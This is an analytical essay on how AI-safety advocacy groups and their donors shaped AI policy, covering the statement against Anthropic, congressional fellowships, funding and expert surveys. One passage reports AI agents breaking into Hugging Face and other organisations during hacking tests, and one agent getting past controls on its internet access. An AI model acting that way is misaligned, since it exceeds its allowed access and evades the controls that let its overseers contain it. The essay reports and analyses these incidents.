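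Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of advanced AI models. The group presumably wanted to discourage other politicians as well as defeat Bores. American law forbids charities such as FLI to support or oppose candidates. That ban does not apply to Anthropic, which in February 2026 gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI regulation.

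In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed documents from at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, including FLI and Encode, the youth group that had worked with FLI in 2023. A sheriff's deputy delivered one of the subpoenas to the home of Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin. OpenAI was defending itself against a lawsuit by Musk over its change from a non-profit to a more commercial structure, and said it wanted to know whether he was behind its critics. Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case but denied taking his money.

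OpenAI had some reason to ask FLI about Musk, who had paid for FLI's first grants. But Calvin said the subpoena to Encode also covered its private messages about a Californian AI safety bill, which had little to do with who paid for Musk's lawsuit. Even a justified subpoena means large legal bills for a small charity. FLI can pay lawyers from its reserve more easily than most of the other recipients. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the tactic.

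A third kind of opponent argues that rich donors have bought AI policy. In *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, Wilcox (2026) points out that Dustin Moskovitz, an early backer of Anthropic, helps fund the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. The centre has placed journalists at the *Guardian* and other newsrooms and offers institutions grants of $50,000 to $500,000 or more. In *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), the Foundation for Freedom Online compares AI safety experts with the people who worked against disinformation on social media, whom it regards as censors. It objects especially to proposals to place outside safety evaluators inside AI companies.

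These critics are right that a few people pay for much of the field, and some of those people own shares in Anthropic. Readers of a newspaper should know who pays its AI reporter. But the critics' evidence is mostly links between people. Wilcox does not show that Moskovitz's money changed a story or a law, and the Foundation for Freedom Online does not show that evaluators would censor anything.

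The accusation doesn't fit FLI well, because its largest donor, Vitalik Buterin, has publicly disowned its campaigns. More accurately, his money freed FLI's directors to pursue their own policy. The companies' donors, by contrast, stand to profit directly from the laws they want, although Moskovitz and Tallinn also have investments that those laws would affect.

### The statement against Anthropic

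By 2026 several safety groups had turned against Anthropic, the company that presented itself as the most careful. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The share sale raised $81.3 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*.

The organisers called their text *The MisAnthropic Statement*, after Musk's favourite insult for Anthropic. In it they urged people to reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". Constantin (2026) sets out their three charges in *'Not a safe AI company'*.

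The first concerns recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic warns that this could escape human control, but in its filing with the US financial regulator it described the process to investors as an advantage, a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of its model, Claude, helps to build the next. Tegmark accused the company of warning in public while being "pedal to the metal" in private (The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026)). Anthropic did describe the process differently to investors, but a prospectus they can read is not really private, and hiding such a plan from shareholders would be worse.

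The second charge is that Anthropic weakened its safety pledges. In February 2026 it dropped a commitment to stop developing models, regardless of what its competitors did, if the models outpaced its safety measures. Anthropic argued that if one company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). This is a serious argument, and FLI itself had said in 2023 that companies would find it easier to slow down together. But Anthropic's competitors were already racing when it made the promise, so it withdrew the promise just as keeping it was becoming harder.

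The third charge is that Anthropic lobbied for rules that suited it and against stronger ones in California and New York. The record is mixed. In 2024 it asked California to weaken a safety bill, then said the amended version would probably do more good than harm. The governor vetoed that bill, and in 2025 Anthropic endorsed a milder one, which became law. People who want very few rules also accuse the company of seeking regulation that serves its own interests, but they object that it wants too many rules.

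This ambiguity helped the organisers attract an unusual mix of signatories. At least 80 people had signed by the first day, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to develop AI as fast as possible, signed alongside Émile Torres, one of that movement's fiercest critics. In *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*, Dellinger (2026) notes that Verdon worries Anthropic will use safety rules to lock out competitors. Dellinger also notes that the wording was vague enough for almost anyone to accept.

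Some supporters of open models had a similar quarrel with Anthropic. In July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led a letter urging Washington not to restrict these models. Google and OpenAI signed it, and Anthropic was the only leading American developer that refused (Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026)). Thomas Wolf, whose company Hugging Face distributes such models, signed the November statement. The list is therefore evidence of widespread distrust of Anthropic, but not of agreement that AI development should slow down.

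Many of the outsiders and their earlier allies also signed. They included Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of FLI; Jason Van Beek, FLI's head of government affairs; Huw Price, who co-founded the Cambridge centre; Nate Soares of MIRI; George Church, who spoke at FLI's launch; and Thomas Dietterich, who won one of FLI's first grants.

Tallinn, who owns shares in Anthropic and sits on FLI's board, is not on the published list of signatories. FLI's two most senior figures signed, and their harsh attack on the company is good evidence that his stake has not made FLI lenient towards it. Their signatures are consistent with the index, in which Anthropic ranked first of nine companies with only a C+. But people who remember only the statement might conclude that Anthropic is worse than Mistral, which scored about an eighth as much.

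Soares explained his own reasons the next day in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, written under his forum name (So8res, 2026). He considered the defence that AI companies cannot stop the race and can only run it more safely than their rivals. He did not claim to know whether that could justify building a technology that threatens everyone, but he argued that anyone who takes on this responsibility has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances. On this view, Anthropic's main failing is that it accepts the race too easily.

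Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment. When a departing employee criticised it in September, it had said it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks (City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*). FLI's index supports the first claim, at least relative to competitors. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) points out that the statement criticised the company's conduct and included no technical test of its models. It also describes an independent trust that can elect most of Anthropic's board, a check on shareholders that few other companies have.

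Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, claimed on X that numerous AI safety groups had privately agreed with the statement but felt unable to sign "without risking relationships or future funding". In his view, Anthropic "has almost, but not entirely, captured the ecosystem meant to hold it accountable".

Hendrycks named none of these groups, so nobody can check the claim, and as the organiser he had an interest in suggesting that more people agreed with him. But the claim is plausible, because much of the field's money already comes from people who own shares in Anthropic, and the company's employees and early investors will have far more to give away after the stock-market listing. Small charities may consider where their next grant might come from even if nobody threatens them.

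Two facts count against the strongest version of his claim. First, Soares signed although SFF had recommended a large grant of Tallinn's money to MIRI the year before, but this is weak evidence because Tallinn himself favours limits on AI. Second, some people who shared the concern had other reasons not to sign. Nathan Lambert, an advocate of open models, believes that Anthropic seeks power but found the statement too strong. An organisation may stay silent because it is afraid, because it disagrees, or because it prefers to influence the company in private.

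### Calls to slow down from inside the industry

The September criticism came from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives". Two of his former colleagues publicly confirmed some of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. He also said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, another team leader, backed the warning too (Fortune, 2026). Wilcox objects that a communications firm was seeking interviews for Coxon, which makes the resignation look less spontaneous but does not affect Hubinger's estimate.

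On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

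FLI had asked for independent audits and a coordinated, verifiable slowdown three years earlier, but the heads of the leading companies had declined to sign its appeal. The biggest change since then was in how the systems behaved. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations in badly configured tests. OpenAI paused some of its training in August and imposed a broader pause in September, after an agent got past controls on its internet access.

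The incidents explain the timing of OpenAI's pause much better than FLI's campaigns do. Neither the call for a ban in October 2025 nor the declaration in March 2026 led any large developer to announce a pause, but OpenAI stopped some of its work within weeks of the attack. It paused the kinds of training and testing that had gone wrong, which engineers with no interest in existential risk would probably also have done to prevent another accident.

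Hacking incidents do not fully explain why Amodei proposed that the whole industry advance more slowly, because a company whose agents attack someone else's computers can improve its security and carry on. The idea of slowing down had circulated for years among people connected with the outsiders' organisations. Amodei had advised Open Philanthropy on FLI's first grants in 2015 and spoken at FLI's Asilomar conference, and Hubinger had worked at MIRI. The outsiders probably influenced the companies' response more through people who joined the companies than through open letters, although nobody can say what Amodei would have thought without the outsiders' influence.

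Commercial interest is another possible explanation. A company ahead of most of its competitors may gain from rules that preserve everyone's position, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. But a slowdown would also reduce its own growth, and investors had little reason to welcome its staff's estimates of the chance of extinction. The motive is hard to judge from an essay, and would be clearer if Anthropic accepted a limit that went against its commercial interests and applied whatever its competitors did. It withdrew a promise of that kind in February.

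The US government did not adopt Amodei's proposals as law. President Trump said he would never "stifle" AI. On 29 September he and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a legally unenforceable accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Seven weeks later Tegmark and Aguirre signed the statement against Anthropic, whose chief executive had called for a slower pace.

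## What research on the field says about the outsiders' influence

Academics began to study AI safety as a community in about 2023. Much of their work supports the charge that a few founders and donors decided which risks count as AI safety. Defenders of the field answer that the outsiders paid for work on a neglected problem that leading machine-learning researchers later judged serious. Both accounts can be partly true, because a small group could have chosen the problem and still chosen well.

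### How the community produces knowledge

The best-known study is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues. It describes AI safety as an epistemic community, a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge, and examines how the community recruits and persuades people in four areas: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. The paper begins with an imagined student who reads *Superintelligence* with a campus group, joins online discussions, takes a job building language models and reads safety papers on the same forums. At each step the student mostly meets people who are already concerned about AI safety.

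Donors can direct a field's attention through prize competitions, even ones that invite challenges to their own views, because they choose the question and the judges. In September 2022, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX offered up to $1.5 million for essays that would change its estimates of the risk from AI. FTX went bankrupt two months later.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, repeats warnings from Ahmed and colleagues that members rely heavily on trust and reputation and that a fairly small group has an outsized influence on policy. But Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine other communities in depth, so they cannot show that AI safety is more closed than AI ethics or particle physics.

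There is also some evidence that views in the field vary. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI-safety experts and found more opposition than expected to the standard view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. FAR AI, the safety organisation that published the interviews, has some reason to present its field as open-minded, but the disagreement suggests that these experts do not simply repeat a donor's opinion.

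The charge about definitions has better support. Ahmed and colleagues wrote that AI safety practitioners generally want to prevent "catastrophic long-term events". *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) points out that even Wikipedia's article, which defines the field broadly, says it is particularly concerned with existential risks. The paper argues against any sharp boundary between catastrophes and other harms. Such a boundary excludes a biased hiring program from AI safety however much damage it does, and the program's critics may then be ineligible for AI-safety grants.

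### The TESCREAL critique

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a broader accusation in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism, according to *TESCREAL*, a page from Gebru's institute, DAIR. Singularitarians expect and usually welcome the Singularity, cosmists hope that people will spread through space and merge with machines, and the Rationalists are the community around LessWrong.

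Gebru and Torres traced these movements through their writings, members and donors. They concluded that the movements descend from Anglo-American eugenics, and that the same ideals motivate both the attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and much of the worry about it. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres also argued that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, because it has no stated purpose to test it against, as a bridge or a drug does. They would prefer developers to build systems for particular tasks.

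*Whose Safety?* (2026) combines this history with Ahmed and colleagues' account to argue that AI safety is badly placed to address racism against black people. Both 2024 papers appeared in a special issue, intended as critique, of the journal *First Monday*. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes the issue's editors' view that the "ideology of a small cohort of industrialists" constrains computer-science publishing.

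The history is accurate for MIRI and FHI, whose founders came from the Extropians' circle. It fits the Cambridge centre much less well, since Martin Rees and Huw Price reached the subject by other routes. Concern about machines escaping control also predates all of these donors. Tech Policy Press's *Contesting AI Safety* traces it to a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label is informative. It groups people who are racing to build AGI with people who want governments to ban it, although their disagreement matters most for policy. Torres and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, even signed the same statement against Anthropic in 2026. *Asterisk*, which published Brennan's reply, receives money from Open Philanthropy, but the objection's validity does not depend on its funding. An idea's origins also do not show whether it is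 true, so a connection to Julian Huxley does not weaken the engineering argument.

### Two groups of researchers

Critics of AI safety often come from AI ethics, which studies bias, surveillance and other present harms. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often researchers in the two fields work together. They collected papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 on safety or ethics, and built a network of their co-authors. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were within one field.

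The 83.1% figure covers only part of the network. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety authors' ties and 68.2% of ethics authors' ties stay within their own group. These percentages are consistent with 83.1% only if that figure excludes everyone who worked on both subjects, which was 2,328 of the 4,564 authors in the network, or 51%. Among the rest, random pairing would keep about half of the ties within a group, so 83.1% still shows a real division. But the two divided groups are both minorities, and a large group worked on both subjects.

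Roytburg and Miller's finding that contact between safety and ethics researchers depends on a few people is weaker. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two groups, but the figure was still 52.9% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. Most of the concentration therefore arises because a few scientists have very many co-authors, as is usual in science.

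*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examines what papers say rather than who wrote them. It covers 1,775 papers from the two main AI-ethics conferences and 1,780 on AI safety. A language model scored how far each paper engaged with the other field and classed 95.4% as disengaged. Only 32 papers attacked the other field outright, and ethics papers were more than four times as likely to do so as safety papers.

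Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the dispute, but their scores cannot distinguish refusal from irrelevance. Racial bias, for example, is not particularly relevant to a paper on how a robot should explore a room safely. The scores are also uncertain, because the researchers' own ratings agreed only moderately with the model's until they read its reasons and changed some of theirs.

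Their analysis of subjects is more useful for judging the charge against the donors. Catastrophic risk appears only in the safety papers, and injustice only in the ethics papers. But safety research is mostly about technical matters such as reliability, adversarial attacks and how systems learn by trial and error. Both fields also study opaque models, poor benchmarks and weak governance. If donors wanted the field to think only about extinction, they did not succeed. But neither study covers funding, so neither can show whether donors caused the division.

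### How much money, and from whom

*Field Building Analysis*, an online compilation, puts philanthropic funding for AI safety at $110 million to $130 million in 2024. This is probably the best available total, but it is a rough estimate from secondary sources. The compilation also counts the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025. The funding comes to only about $110,000 per worker before computing costs, so companies and governments must employ or support many of them.

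SFF allocated $24.0 million in 2024. If AI's share was the same as in 2025, about $21 million of this went to AI, or 16% to 19% of the field's philanthropic funding that year. Rough estimates usually put Open Philanthropy's share at half or somewhat more. The fortunes of Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn therefore probably supplied between two-thirds and four-fifths of the total.

These shares could be wrong for several reasons:

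- The total leaves out spending by AI companies on their own safety teams, and by governments. The British taskforce of 2023 started with £100 million, about as much as all the philanthropy in 2024.
- Money that passes through several charities may appear more than once. The Lightcone Foundation's $45.2 million payment to FLI in 2025, for example, moved money within one group.
- A grant for several years may count entirely in the first. Georgetown's $55 million in 2019 would have been nearly half of a year's total at the 2024 rate.
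- Giving changes quickly. SFF's allocations rose by 45% between 2024 and 2025.

Tax records could provide a better estimate. *Mapping Philanthropic Support of Science* (2022) used the tax forms of 685,397 non-profits to trace nearly a million grants to universities and research institutions. No similar study of AI safety seems to exist, and one would still miss most grants to foreign organisations and could not identify the donors behind donor-advised funds.

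Despite these uncertainties, funding is concentrated enough to support part of the charge. A researcher who wants to work on AI safety outside companies and governments has few funders to apply to, and two rejections may end the project. Donors have much less control over researchers who work for companies.

### Fellows in Washington

The best-documented example of donors' political influence is a fellowship programme in Washington. In the Politico article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Neither Open Philanthropy nor the fellowship's founder, the political scientist Remco Zwetsloot, is an outsider in the sense that Bostrom and Max Tegmark are. But Open Philanthropy was the field's largest donor, and critics thought its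 money was spreading the outsiders' main concern.

In 2022, Open Philanthropy awarded $2,869,940 for the first group, or about $191,000 for each of the 15 fellows it names. The sum also covered other programme costs and grants to some host organisations. Five of the 15 went to government offices, including Senator Martin Heinrich's, and ten to think tanks and other non-profits. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Zwetsloot co-founded, then took over the programme. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that most fellows received $105,000 a year (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023). Horizon paid the fellows and the host offices supervised their work, under a 1970 law that lets non-profits lend staff to the government.

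Horizon fellows were close to people writing AI policy. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators working with Chuck Schumer on AI, each had a fellow who worked on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow had moved straight from OpenAI to the office of Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license developers of advanced AI. At least two fellows attended a closed AI Insight Forum in September 2023. Open Philanthropy said on its website that fellows would help with "drafting legislation".

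Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Bordelon that the focus on existential danger would lead to unsuitable policies and that licensing would entrench the largest companies. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on subjects in which their funder had a stake. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI, oversaw Open Philanthropy's grants on AI policy and sat on Anthropic's board.

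Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that the organisation had played no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows. He said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and that strict rules would burden the big companies most. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from his investment to philanthropy. Zwetsloot said Horizon pursued no policy goals, did not select applicants for their beliefs about AI and did not direct them to particular offices. Both men pointed out that other groups also pay for congressional fellows. One of them, TechCongress, has placed 140 people, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026).

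The answer about selection is not entirely convincing. In a document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy invited candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", although it also said the programme valued ideological diversity. Horizon stressed its independence but did not tell Bordelon what share of its budget came from Open Philanthropy. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $11.8 million in 2023 grants from Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, about 99% of the grants listed for that year.

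Bordelon's critics showed that the fellows had access, but did not identify a clause that any fellow had written or a senator whose mind one had changed. Some hosts described different work. Young's fellow dealt mainly with biotechnology, and an aide said the Senate Commerce Committee's fellow had worked largely on a law that supports the chip industry. Congress never passed a licensing law. Lazzaro (2023), in Fortune, wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence", which is too strong, because Horizon listed its fellows and their hosts on its website. Even so, a voter who wrote to a senator about AI could not easily tell who was paying the person who dealt with the letter.

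The fellowships filled a gap that still exists. *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (Irwin, 2026) reported in October that no member of the House of Representatives seemed to employ anyone directly to work only on AI. Companies also compete to fill the gap. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025 and Google $16.5 million, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Not all of that lobbying concerned AI, but the total was about a third of a year's philanthropic spending on AI safety. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which Moskovitz's money helps support, publishes Transformer, so even reporting on this subject often depends on the same donors.

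### Whether machine-learning researchers came to agree

Defenders of the outsiders say that experts eventually confirmed their concern. AI Impacts, a forecasting project, has tested this by surveying researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. Each time, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. The share who wanted society to prioritise AI-safety research more rose from about half in 2016 to 69% in 2022 and 70% in 2023.

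The 2022 survey ended before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so neither the chatbot nor the pause letter can explain the rise since 2016. The outsiders' conferences and grants may have contributed, but earlier language models may have too. Between 2022 and 2023, respondents' median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 to 2047, but their median estimate of the danger did not change.

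These surveys show that many researchers take the risk seriously, but not that they share the outsiders' priorities. In 2023 just over half called the alignment problem very important or among the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think working on it was more valuable than working on other problems. Only about 15% of those invited took part, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. AI Impacts, which ran the 2023 survey, also began as a MIRI project and took money from FLI. In a 2022 survey that provides a useful check, Julian Michael and other academics in language processing found that 36% of respondents thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

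Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are the most important individual cases, because they helped to invent deep learning. Bengio had known the argument about AI risk for years, through students and Stuart Russell's work, and spoke at FLI's Asilomar conference in 2017. He has said he paid it too little attention because he thought human-level AI was decades or more away, and because he wanted to feel good about his own research. After using ChatGPT for some time, he shortened his estimate to between five and 20 years.

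Hinton had also met the argument by 2015, when he said in a *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom that he doubted people would use advanced AI well but did not expect it before 2070. In 2023 he gave technical reasons for changing his estimate. He said that language models contained far more knowledge than any person although they had far fewer connections than a brain, so their method of learning might be better than the brain's. Thousands of copies of a model could also learn different things and share them immediately, which people cannot do.

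Both men say that better AI systems changed their minds about timing after years of argument had failed to. This counts against the idea that donors bought their agreement, but it also means the outsiders can claim only some of the credit. When Hinton explains why a capable system might be dangerous, he says it would seek control as a step towards almost any goal. Steve Omohundro and Bostrom had made that argument years earlier, before the systems improved.

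People do not always know why they changed their minds, and a scientist may prefer to credit the evidence rather than a philosopher for the change. The same evidence did not persuade everyone. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio and Hinton. He also spoke at Asilomar and has seen the same progress, but still thinks fears of extinction are misplaced.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

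The outsiders' influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them. Nobody can observe what would have happened, because there is no world in which ChatGPT appeared but FHI and FLI had never existed, and no second field of AI research, without the outsiders' involvement, to use as a comparison.

Organisations' reports on themselves make their influence even harder to judge. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page that seeks donations for Horizon, says every fellow who finished the programme stayed in policy or public service. But people who apply for a policy fellowship usually want a career in policy, so the figure means little unless it is compared with the figure for applicants whom Horizon rejected. *Field Building Analysis* reports that 37% of one training course's 2022 students now work full-time on AI safety, a figure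 that needs the same kind of comparison. Similarly, offices in Congress that ask for an AI fellow were probably already more interested in AI than those that do not.

Researchers could measure one part of the outsiders' influence much better by comparing the later work of teams that narrowly won grants in FLI's 2015 competition with that of teams that narrowly lost. The two groups were probably similar, so the comparison would show whether the grants drew people into AI safety or paid for research they would have done anyway. FLI's reviewers scored the proposals, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.
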